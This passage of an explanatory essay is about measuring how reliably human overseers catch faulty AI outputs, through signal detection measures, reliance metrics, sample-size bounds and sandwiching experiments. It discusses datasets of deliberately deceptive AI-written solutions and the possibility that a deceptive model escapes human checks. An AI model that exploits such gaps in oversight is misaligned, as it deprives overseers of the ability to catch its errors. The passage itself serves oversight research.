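| CELS Law | Arguments on US contract and evidence law | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers | 40 / 40 |
| CELS Lojban | Arguments about which sentence is grammatical | As for law | 120 / 192 |
| CELS Surgery | Arguments on surgical questions | As for law | 212 / 220 |

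For CELS, the experts marked every sentence that seemed illogical, untrue or misleading and explained what was wrong. Two experts reviewed each surgery or Lojban sentence, and the researchers labelled it flawed only if both objected. Three reviewed each legal sentence, and two objections were enough. The Lojban reviewers included a former chair of the committee that defines the language.

For GPQA Diamond Plus, 20 validators, 17 of whom had relevant PhDs, checked correct solutions and reviewed 198 deceptive ones drafted by GPT-4. The researchers asked for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a calculator and internet access, and for a clear first error whose position other experts would agree on. The validators changed 165 of the deceptive drafts and accepted the other 33.

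For Python650, two programmers judged whether each program was correct and had to supply four test cases that it passed or one that it failed. They then criticised an argument that the program was correct and another that it was not. A computer science lecturer decided the 32 cases where the programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label.

These annotations let a researcher measure whether an overseer rejects a flawed solution and whether they can explain where it goes wrong and why. Explaining the flaw is hard even for experts. When skilled programmers examined flawed arguments about the Python programs, their explanations matched the reference explanation 59.6% of the time. When an argument reached the right verdict about the program by faulty reasoning, their explanations matched only 26.4% of the time. A language model judged the matches, and Recchia and colleagues think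 the low agreement may be partly because errors are hard to describe consistently.

The researchers tested only AI models and experts on the datasets, so catch rates for non-experts still need to be measured. They warn that a deceptive model may produce a different mix of errors. The material comes from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released in 2023 and early 2024. The datasets are useful for comparing people or methods of helping them, but they can't establish how well anyone checks a current model's outputs.

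### Choosing the overseers and their conditions

A catch rate depends on who is checking and under what conditions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the visible checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The six beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the result of a test with only a few tasks depends as much on which tasks are chosen as on who takes it.

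If a test is about outputs that overseers could not have produced, the tester should show that they couldn't. GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) has a good design for this. Specialists wrote science questions, and other specialists in the same field answered them. Skilled people from other fields then tried the same questions with free use of the web. If the specialists succeed and the others fail, the question is probably beyond a capable non-expert, even with a search engine. Sandwiching experiments need this kind of gap between experts and non-experts. However, the comparison measures how well people answer questions, not how well they check answers or how well today's models perform.

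Years of experience can be a poor guide to expertise. OpenAI's contractors had a median of five years with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took around 50 minutes per review. They still caught fewer planted bugs than the AI critics did, partly because they didn't know the software libraries involved. Overseers in a test should have the tools they would have at work, and the tester should record what each overseer knows about the specific material.

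Pay can bias verdicts toward accepting or rejecting. If 2% of outputs are faulty and the tester pays a bonus for each correct verdict, someone who accepts everything without reading it will earn 98% of the possible bonus. A bonus that reflects how much harm a missed fault would do in practice would avoid this.

Workload is harder to reproduce. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people who use AI agents supervise them while trying to do their own work. They approve one request after another until they stop paying attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue", and they can't read everything the agents produce. The paper also argues that long use of such systems erodes the skills that checking requires. A one-hour test in a quiet laboratory would show none of these effects. A tester could run sessions that last a full working day,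 give overseers other tasks to finish, and test them again after a few months.

### How rare the errors are

Many tests make half the outputs faulty because this gives the most information for the fewest outputs. Evidence from inspection tasks suggests that this split can also overstate how well the overseer catches faults. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

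*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to show larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average. If overseers of AI outputs behave in the same way, a test with half its outputs faulty will overstate both their catch rate and their false-alarm rate in a job where faults are rare.

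*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

The practice items in a test can also shift overseers' judgement. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had people on a crowdsourcing platform look for cancerous cells in images of blood. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed such a cell. The researchers mixed in other images and told people the right answer after each of these. When half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Training overseers on a half-faulty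 set may therefore lead them to catch more faulty outputs in the test without making them better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

Using several overseers does not always help. In earlier data that Epping and colleagues analysed, students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells on average when only 10% of images showed one. Majority votes among seven students appeared to miss even more, because a majority tends to be wrong when its members are wrong more than half the time.

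We don't know how far this applies to someone reading code or a legal memo. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right, and people who check AI outputs rarely learn that. In some classification tasks without feedback, people become more willing to report a target as targets become rarer. I expect overseers to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, but a test has to establish how much larger.

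Testing at a realistic fault rate takes a lot of time. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a set with 60 faulty outputs needs 3,000 in total, and an overseer who spent ten minutes on each would take 500 hours. If 10% are faulty, the set needs only 600. A reasonable compromise is to test most overseers with about 10% of outputs faulty and a smaller group with 50% faulty. If performance at 10% differs from performance at 50%, performance at 2% is probably further in the same direction.

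An organisation could also insert outputs with known answers into real work, which keeps faults fairly rare and the workload realistic. This measures how well people check but may not improve their checking. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting cases with known answers did not raise sensitivity above that of ordinary double screening.

### Time and the cost of a check

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the more central case is an AI system that takes many actions, each of which people could understand given enough time, and that people focus too much on outputs no human could ever understand. Developers of such a system have to decide how much human labour to devote to each action, which determines how subtle a problem they can detect. Better oversight methods would give the same quality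 for less human time. Shlegeris also separates throughput, the number of checks a team can carry out, from latency, the delay before each verdict.

On this view, a catch rate means little unless we know how long people spent checking. Shlegeris doesn't provide catch rates for different budgets, but he says he would like to see research on how oversight quality changes with the resources people devote to it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Anyone who noticed a defect then needed time to fix it, so the difference suggests but doesn't show that an extra five minutes would have helped the others. A tester would have to assign time limits at random to find out.

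Suppose a tester did this for code changes and got the catch rates and false-alarm rates in the table below. A company has 1,000 changes to check, 50 of them faulty, and 100 hours of reviewers' time. Its reviewers check changes in random order until the time runs out.

| Time per change | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Changes checked | Faulty changes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
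| 2 minutes | 40% | 12% | 1,000 | 20 | 114 |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 8% | 600 | 18 | 46 |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 6% | 200 | 7 | 11 |

The two-minute check has the worst catch rate but catches the most faulty changes, and it uses only a third of the available hours. It also produces 114 false alarms, which take up other people's time. If a single faulty change could bring down a hospital's records system, the company might prefer to spend 30 minutes per change and let the rest wait. A single catch rate measured at whatever pace suited the volunteers would not help the company choose between these options.

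### A specification for short code changes

The following plan tests how well developers check short changes to Python code. The sizes are illustrative.

1. Define the category so that anyone can tell whether a change belongs to it. Here it covers changes of at most 50 lines that one named version of a model writes to meet a written requirement, and that pass the project's visible tests.

2. Write down the claim before collecting any data. For example, professional developers with five minutes per change miss at most 20% of faulty changes and reject at most 10% of sound ones.

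3. Have the model write changes for several hundred real requirements. Keep every change that fits the definition, including the dull ones.

4. Establish the ground truth. Run each change against hidden tests that cover the requirement and its edge cases. Ask two developers who know the project to review it separately without a time limit, and a third to settle disagreements. Investigate failed tests in case the test itself is at fault, and count the changes that remain in dispute.

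5. Choose 40 changes with natural faults and 180 sound ones. Plant faults in copies of 20 of the sound changes. Each copy should fail a hidden test but still pass the visible ones, and its explanation should fit the altered code. The pool then has 60 faulty and 180 sound changes. No overseer should see both the original and the altered copy of a change.

6. Recruit 60 overseers from the people who would do this work. Assign 40 at random to a main group, in which 10% of changes are faulty, and 20 to a comparison group, in which half are. Tell both groups only what developers would normally know about the model's reliability.

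7. Give each overseer 60 changes, 20 each with limits of two, five and 15 minutes. That takes up to seven hours and 20 minutes per person. Rotate the changes between time limits, and shuffle their order. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people dealt with 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

8. Let overseers run the code, read documentation and search the web, but keep the hidden tests from them. Give no feedback until the end. Dissanayake's participants dealt with 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen their first results, though practice may explain part of the rise.

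9. Require a verdict when the time runs out. An overseer who rejects a change should also say what it does wrong and, if possible, give an input that makes it fail. Record how much time they actually used.

10. Report the catch rate and false-alarm rate at each time limit, with separate figures for the two groups and separate catch rates for natural and planted faults. The main group will give about 80 verdicts on faulty changes at each limit. If the catch rate is 60%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and somewhat more in practice because verdicts from the same person, or on the same change, are not independent. Halving that margin would take about four times as many verdicts.

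## Turning verdicts into scores

Two developers who take the same test may get different catch rates because one is better at seeing faults, or because one is more willing to reject anything that looks odd. Signal detection theory gives separate numbers for the ability to see faults and the willingness to reject code. The distinction is useful because a developer who can't see the faults may need training or better tools, while one who sees them but lets doubtful code through may only need different instructions.

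### Ability and willingness to reject

The theory assumes that every output makes the overseer suspicious to some degree. Faulty outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the amount varies, so some sound outputs look worse than some faulty ones. The overseer rejects an output when suspicion passes a threshold.

In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) for each kind of output, and both curves have the same spread. Take one standard deviation as the unit, and put the average for sound outputs at 0 and the average for faulty ones at d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). An overseer whose threshold is at k then has these rates:

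- false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)
- catch rate = Φ(d′ − k)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x, and z is its inverse, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. Applying z to the two lines gives −k and d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold and leaves the overseer's sensitivity:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The criterion, c, is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two averages, k − d′/2, which works out as:

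c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

An overseer with a positive c is reluctant to reject outputs, and one with a negative c rejects them readily. The three imaginary reviewers below are equally good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Right verdicts if 10% of outputs are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 16% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 81% |
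| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0 | 69% |
| Strict | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 | 53% |

Ranking the reviewers by their share of correct verdicts would put the lenient one far ahead, even though that reviewer misses half the faults. Sensitivity (d′) also helps in comparing studies that differ in which verdict they call a "hit", because swapping the labels changes only the sign of c and leaves d′ the same.

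Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying this framework to people who oversee AI. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so the tester has to choose a standard of fairness first, since there is otherwise no ground truth for unfairness. They also describe how features of the task, the system and the person could affect sensitivity or the tendency to report errors.

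*Can We Trust the Judge?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, would apply the same measures to people who judge AI debates. The judge would rate the truth of each smaller claim in a debate as well as picking a winner, so one debate would produce many verdicts. The proposal has no experimental results yet. It equates a d′ of about 1 with 75% correct and a d′ of about 2 with 84%, but the 75% figure is too high for someone who judges one claim at a time with c = 0. The share correct is then Φ(d′/2), which gives 69% and 84%. The 75% figure roughly fits a different test, in which the judge sees a true and a false claim side by side and picks the true one.

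Separating d′ from c can change how we read an experiment. *Beyond Accuracy* considers what happens when an overseer, here a language model, sees a longer record of how an AI system reached its recommendation. The longer record might impress the overseer and make errors harder to catch, which would lower d′. Or it might give the overseer more to verify and therefore more reasons to object, which would make c more negative. The paper concludes that longer records shifted the criterion towards rejection and raised false alarms. A tester who looked only at the catch rate could have mistaken this for better checking.

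Small tests give unstable values of d′. The commuter who caught two of three wrong train times and rejected one of seven right ones has a d′ of 1.5. If the commuter had caught only one wrong time, d′ would have been 0.6. Catching all three would have made d′ infinite, because z is infinite at a catch rate of 100%. A common fix is to count half a miss in that case, which would give a d′ of 2.0, but it would be better to test the commuter on more train times.

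### Twelve experts and 26 planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how well experts review an AI system's ratings. The system scores a teaching video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives a reason for each score. The researchers used 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, which gave 120 scores. They recruited 12 people from universities in Taiwan, all with at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience.

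The experts first scored every video without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw those scores and the reasons for them, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the AI could be wrong but did not mention that they had altered anything.

The researchers had replaced 34 of the AI's scores, at most three per video, with scores at least two points away from the originals. They later discarded eight of these errors because expert consensus was unclear or because the errors required knowledge from outside the video. Of the remaining 26 planted errors, nine were too generous and 17 were too harsh. The researchers call these false positives and false negatives, respectively, referring to the AI's mistakes rather than the experts'. For comparison, they used 80 unaltered scores within one point of the ground truth.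 They left out six unaltered scores that were further off, so the catch rate covers only planted errors.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 51% of the generous errors and 40% of the harsh ones. They also rejected 10% of the sound scores. Bigger errors were easier to catch, and the experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

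To convert the pooled rates, take z(0.44) ≈ −0.15 and z(0.10) ≈ −1.28:

- d′ = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.13
- c = −½(−0.15 − 1.28) ≈ 0.72

So the experts had a moderate ability to tell bad scores from good ones, and they were reluctant to reject.

These rates depend on counting a rating of 3 as acceptance, so Dong and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which uses every possible cutoff. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error received lower agreement than a randomly chosen sound score, with ties counting as half. It was 0.77, and guessing would give 0.5. In the simple bell-curve model, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), so 0.77 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05. This is close to the 1.13 calculated from the single cutoff, so the choice of cutoff probably didn't distort the result much.

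Pooling the experts is a bigger concern, because it can lower d′ when they differ in strictness. Two overseers could both have a d′ of 2, one very lenient (c = 1) and the other very strict (c = −1). The lenient one catches 50% of faults with 2% false alarms, and the strict one catches 98% with 50% false alarms. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. If the 12 experts differed in strictness, the pooled d′ of 1.13 probably understates how well a typical expert could tell errors from sound scores.

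The ground truth is also somewhat weak, because a single researcher decided the correct scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's own comments. The AUC hardly changed (0.77 to 0.78) when the researchers instead used four summaries of the experts' first-round scores, which the AI could not have influenced. But those scores can also miss errors. In a video on cell division, the narrator put DNA replication in the wrong phase. The AI detected the error, though all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round.

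### What a rejection is worth

Suppose a university used experts with these rates to review 1,000 AI scores, and assume that 5% of the scores were faulty. In the test itself, 26 of the 106 scores used, about a quarter, were faulty. The experts would reject 22 of the 50 faulty scores and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 22 of the 117 rejections, or 19%, would be justified. This share is the positive predictive value of a rejection.

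The other 883 scores would pass, and 28 of them would be faulty. The review would therefore reduce the share of faulty scores from 5% to about 3.2%. In general, with base rate p, catch rate C and false-alarm rate F:

- share of rejections that are justified = pC / [pC + (1 − p)F]
- share of accepted outputs that are faulty = p(1 − C) / [p(1 − C) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

| Faulty before review | Rejections that are justified | Faulty among accepted outputs |
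|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59% | 17.2% |
| 5% | 19% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.6% |

The table assumes that the experts' rates stay the same as faults become rarer, although people often miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Even so, it shows why a justified-rejection rate from a test with many planted errors is a poor guide to ordinary work. At a 1% base rate, about 23 of every 24 rejections would be mistaken, and staff who handled them might soon stop taking rejections seriously.

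The university could tell its experts to be stricter. With the same ability and c = 0, they would catch 71% of the faults but also reject 29% of the sound scores. Faults among accepted scores would fall to about 2.1%, but rejections would rise from 117 to 307 per 1,000. Improving the experts' ability would reduce faults further. With a d′ of 2 and the current 10% false-alarm rate, they would catch 76% of the faults, and only 1.4% of accepted scores would be faulty.

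The best degree of strictness depends on the costs. In the bell-curve model, the criterion that minimises total cost is:

c = ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ] / d′

At a 5% base rate, a criterion of 0.72 is right for these experts if a miss is between eight and nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the right criterion is 0. An organisation therefore can't know whether its overseers are too lenient until it decides how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

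### Noticing an error and acting on it

The experts in the EduPanel study seldom changed their own scores. They revised 21% of their 312 scores where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% of their 960 scores where it was sound. Of the revised scores on planted errors, 17% moved towards the planted score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. An expert whose own score was right should keep it after spotting a bad one from the AI, so this finding is less worrying than it may sound. Agreement ratings didn't lead to any further action, so we can't tell from the study how often the same experts would have blocked an output if that had been their job.

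In research on AI advice, appropriate reliance is a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that counting how often people follow correct advice isn't enough to measure it, because someone's answer may match the advice only because they already thought the same thing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

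Two measures use only the cases in which the person's first answer disagreed with the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct final answers among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the same share among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas for both.

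Suppose a paralegal answers 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a chatbot. At first, both are right on 65 and both are wrong on five. On another 20, the paralegal is wrong and the chatbot is right, and the paralegal switches on 15. On the last ten, the paralegal is right and the chatbot is wrong, and the paralegal keeps the right answer on four. If the paralegal never changes an answer that the chatbot agrees with, the paralegal follows 80 of the chatbot's 85 correct answers, or 94%. But relative AI reliance is only 75% (15 of 20), and relative self-reliance is 40% (4 of 10). The 94% doesn't count the six questions on which the paralegal gave up a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one.

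These two measures, like the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, have to be read together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who got explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people who got explanations based only on features of the case. But they kept their own correct answers less often than people who got no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. The same pattern would appear if people had simply become more willing to follow the AI.

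*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But explanations increased people's acceptance of right and wrong AI advice by about the same amount. In one of the comparisons, people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. So the higher score is poor evidence that explanations helped people recognise wrong advice.

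Researchers have not settled on one way to measure this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Ten measured reliance by final decisions alone, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two examined whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22, so the results may not apply to professionals.

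Schemmer and colleagues' approach also requires a first answer from the overseer, who can give one for a yes-or-no question but often can't for a 40-page research report. For long outputs, a tester could instead ask the overseer to list suspected faults and then, separately, to decide whether to release the output. If the overseer lists a fault but still releases the output, they noticed the fault but did not act on it.

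### Scoring confidence

An overseer might reject an output because they are certain it is faulty or because they have a slight doubt. To tell these cases apart, a tester can ask for the probability that the output is faulty. The overseer is well calibrated if about 30% of the outputs they give a 30% chance of being faulty turn out to be faulty, and likewise for other percentages.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. It is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability of a fault and y is 1 if the output is faulty and 0 if it is sound. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Because the error is squared, people get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A bonus tied to the score would therefore avoid the problem Wen and colleagues had with bonuses that discouraged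 people from choosing 50%.

An overseer checks 100 outputs, ten of them faulty. The overseer gives 20 outputs a 30% chance of being faulty, and six of these are. The overseer gives the other 80 a 5% chance, and four of these are faulty. This overseer is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.080. Somebody who said 10% every time, without reading anything, would also be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.090. When faults are rare, a Brier score near zero therefore doesn't by itself show that an overseer can spot them, and the tester should compare it with p(1 − p), the score for always stating the base rate p.

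Suppose a second overseer suspects the same 20 outputs but says 90% instead of 30%. The Brier score rises to 0.152, much worse than for the person who read nothing. Yet the second overseer is as good as the first at telling the outputs apart. An organisation that knew this could correct the problem by treating a stated 90% as 30%, but no such correction would help with the person who always says 10%. Calibration and sensitivity are therefore worth reporting separately, alongside the Brier score.

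*Can We Trust the Judge?* suggests another measure, meta-d′, which expresses how well a judge's confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones, in the same units as d′. A meta-d′ of less than half of d′ is a sign that confidence carries little information about which verdicts are right. The proposal treats it as a sign of poor calibration, but a poorly calibrated judge who was far too confident on every verdict could still have a high meta-d′, as long as they were more confident when they were right.

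At least one experiment with human judges reports calibration along with accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that judges were more accurate and better calibrated when they heard two AI advisers on opposing sides than when they heard only one.

### How many faulty outputs a test needs

An overseer who checks 60 faulty outputs and catches them all could still have a nonzero miss rate. Someone with a miss rate of m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching all n faulty outputs. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. This rate is close to 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 catches and no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 5%.

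To support a claim that an overseer misses at most 1% of faults, a test needs about 300 faulty outputs and no misses. One miss raises the requirement to about 470 outputs, and two raise it to about 630. Even an overseer whose true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 300.

The requirement applies to each category separately, so an organisation with 20 categories needs 6,000 faulty outputs. If it relies on natural errors and 5% of outputs are faulty, it must establish the ground truth for about 120,000 outputs to find them. Planting errors takes much less work, but then the bound applies only to errors like the planted ones.

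Testing 20 categories also gives an overseer more chances to pass one by luck. To keep the chance of any lucky pass at 5%, the tester needs a stricter bound of about 6/n, which requires 600 faulty outputs per category.

Few organisations will test enough faulty outputs to support a 1% limit. A 20% limit requires only 14 faulty outputs with no misses, and a 5% limit requires 59. An organisation that can test only 60 faulty outputs per category should not claim a limit below about 5%, even if its overseers catch every one.

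### Repeated outputs and repeated overseers

The 3/n rule assumes that each verdict is a separate piece of evidence. The EduPanel study collected 312 verdicts on planted errors, but they came from 12 experts judging the same 26 errors. If those errors happened to be easy, all 12 experts would catch them all, and the result would reveal little about harder ones. With 312 separate pieces of evidence, a perfect result would give an upper bound of about 1%. If the experts always agreed, the test would have only 26 pieces of evidence, and the upper bound would be about 11%.

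Real cases fall in between. If each error has m verdicts and the correlation between two people's verdicts on the same error is ρ, then N verdicts are worth roughly N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, the 312 verdicts would be worth about 73. The margin of error on the 44% catch rate would then be about 11 points either way, rather than the 5.5 points you get by treating all the verdicts as independent. Verdicts by the same person are also correlated, since a lenient expert is lenient throughout.

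A mixed model deals with both problems at once. It can use the same bell curves as d′:

P(overseer i rejects output j) = Φ(a + b·fⱼ + uᵢ + vᵢ·fⱼ + wⱼ)

Here fⱼ is 1 if output j is faulty and 0 if it is sound. For a typical overseer and a typical output, a is z(false-alarm rate) and b is d′. The term uᵢ is how much more readily overseer i rejects outputs than a typical overseer does, vᵢ is how much better or worse overseer i is at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, and wⱼ is how suspicious output j looks to everyone. The analyst treats uᵢ, vᵢ and wⱼ as random draws and estimates how widely each varies, so the margins of error reflect how much the result would vary with other overseers or outputs. The model also avoids the distortion caused by averaging lenient and strict overseers together.

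Dong and colleagues used a simpler method for the AUC. They repeatedly drew 12 videos at random from the original 12, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the AUC each time, which gave a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.80. They warn that 12 videos are too few for this method to be reliable, so they also left out each video in turn, and the AUC stayed between 0.76 and 0.78. Because both checks keep the same 12 experts, they give some indication of how these experts would do on other videos, but not of how another 12 experts would do.

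How much this matters depends on the claim. A tester who wants to certify one reviewer can give that person 300 different faulty outputs and ignore how other reviewers vary. A claim about "professional developers" needs many developers as well as many outputs, so 300 verdicts from each of three people would be a poor basis for it.

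## Comparing the overseer with accepting every answer

Even a precise catch rate isn't enough to determine whether checking is better than the deference baseline of accepting every answer. The hospital pharmacist could catch every faulty answer but reject so many correct ones that accepting everything would have been right more often.

### More wrong verdicts, fewer faults

Suppose a model is correct 95% of the time and an overseer checks 1,000 of its outputs. The overseer rejects 60% of the incorrect outputs and 8% of the correct ones.

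| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 76 | 874 | 950 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

The overseer is right 904 times (30 + 874), or 90.4%. Someone who accepted every output without reading it would be right 95% of the time. But only 20 of the 894 outputs the overseer accepts are faulty, or about 2.2%, compared with 5% for someone who accepts everything.

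Compared with accepting every answer, an overseer gains one correct verdict for each justified rejection and loses one for each false alarm. They therefore beat this baseline on accuracy only if more than half of their rejections are justified, and here only 30 of 106 are. To beat it while catching 60% of the faults, an overseer would have to reject fewer than about 3% of the sound outputs. The same overseer would look better with a worse model, and at these rates would beat the baseline if more than about 12% of outputs were faulty. Reducing the share of faults among accepted outputs is much easier, because it only requires a catch rate higher than the false-alarm rate.

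Which figure to use depends on what happens after a rejection. Accuracy is the right one when rejecting an answer means adopting its opposite. If the outputs are yes-or-no decisions about refunds, and a clerk's rejection reverses the decision, each false alarm creates an error. The company would end up with 96 wrong decisions with the clerk, compared with 50 without.

The share of faults among accepted outputs is the right measure when rejected outputs go to somebody else or nobody uses them. Suppose an expert re-examines the 106 rejected outputs and corrects the 30 faulty ones. Then 980 of the 1,000 outputs are correct. The expert would have found only about five faults in 106 outputs picked at random, so the overseer's selection helps them find almost six times as many. If the organisation instead throws rejected outputs away, it loses 76 sound outputs to stop 30 faulty ones. Throwing them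 away is worthwhile if using a faulty output is more than about 2.5 times as bad as losing a sound one.

Accuracy can also mislead a developer who uses the verdicts for training. An overseer who accepts every answer produces labels that are 95% right but all the same, so a reward model can't learn from them which outputs are better.

The baseline also depends on how many of the test's outputs are faulty. If half are faulty, accepting everything is right 50% of the time, and the same overseer scores 76%. Recchia and colleagues raise a related concern about experiments in which an AI system argues for the wrong answer half the time. People who defer to the AI do badly in these experiments, so the results can't directly show how people behave when they know the model is usually right.

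### Sandwiching

To compare people with a model on questions they can't answer alone, an experimenter needs someone who can grade the results. This is the idea behind sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She suggested choosing a task at which a model is more capable than some people and less capable than others, then helping the less capable people reproduce the more capable people's judgements. Her main example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had been trained on a great deal of medical text and could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default imitated a random internet user.

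*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Bowman and colleagues, sets out the procedure in more detail:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model has the potential to do better than typical people but does worse than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get the model to perform the task reliably. They may question it or retrain it, but they get no help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written.
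3. The non-experts continue until they are convinced that the model's performance is good enough.
4. The experts then review the results and compare them with what the model does under their own supervision.
5. The researchers revise the method and repeat the process until they can say whether it works, how often it fails and how harmful the failures would be.

The aim is a method that non-experts can use correctly on the first attempt, without anyone telling them whether they succeeded. Developers could then try the method on models that are better than every expert, though it might not work there. Any expert help in step 2 would undermine this aim, and Cotra agreed with a commenter that she should have emphasised this more.

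The same commenter thought people had faced this problem for centuries without solving it. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. The commenter expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would get a much better contract.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version of sandwiching. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other, QuALITY, used questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question, so they lacked time rather than knowledge.

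Five people worked on each task. The researchers excluded one person from each group because these two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, and so didn't count as non-experts. The other four in each group answered 100 questions with help from the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, and a different 100 without it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
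| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the best prompting, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version that a preference model scored highest. On MMLU it also saw five example questions with answers. People using the model scored about 18 points higher on both tasks than the model did when asked directly, but only about 10 points higher than it did with the best prompting. The apparent benefit of adding a person therefore depends a lot on how hard the experimenter tries to get good answers from the model alone.

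Participants found several ways to test the model's claims. On MMLU, they asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, and they reset the conversation to see whether the model would repeat a claim. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the story.

The participants were too confident, though. When the researchers combined the four people's answers, weighting each by confidence, the combined answers that reached the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which people who supervise a model on unsolved problems can't do. Bowman and colleagues list both problems among the reasons not to rely on the method for high-stakes work.

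### What people knew already

A person can beat both the model and their own unaided score without checking any of the model's answers, by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest that this partly explains the result on MMLU.

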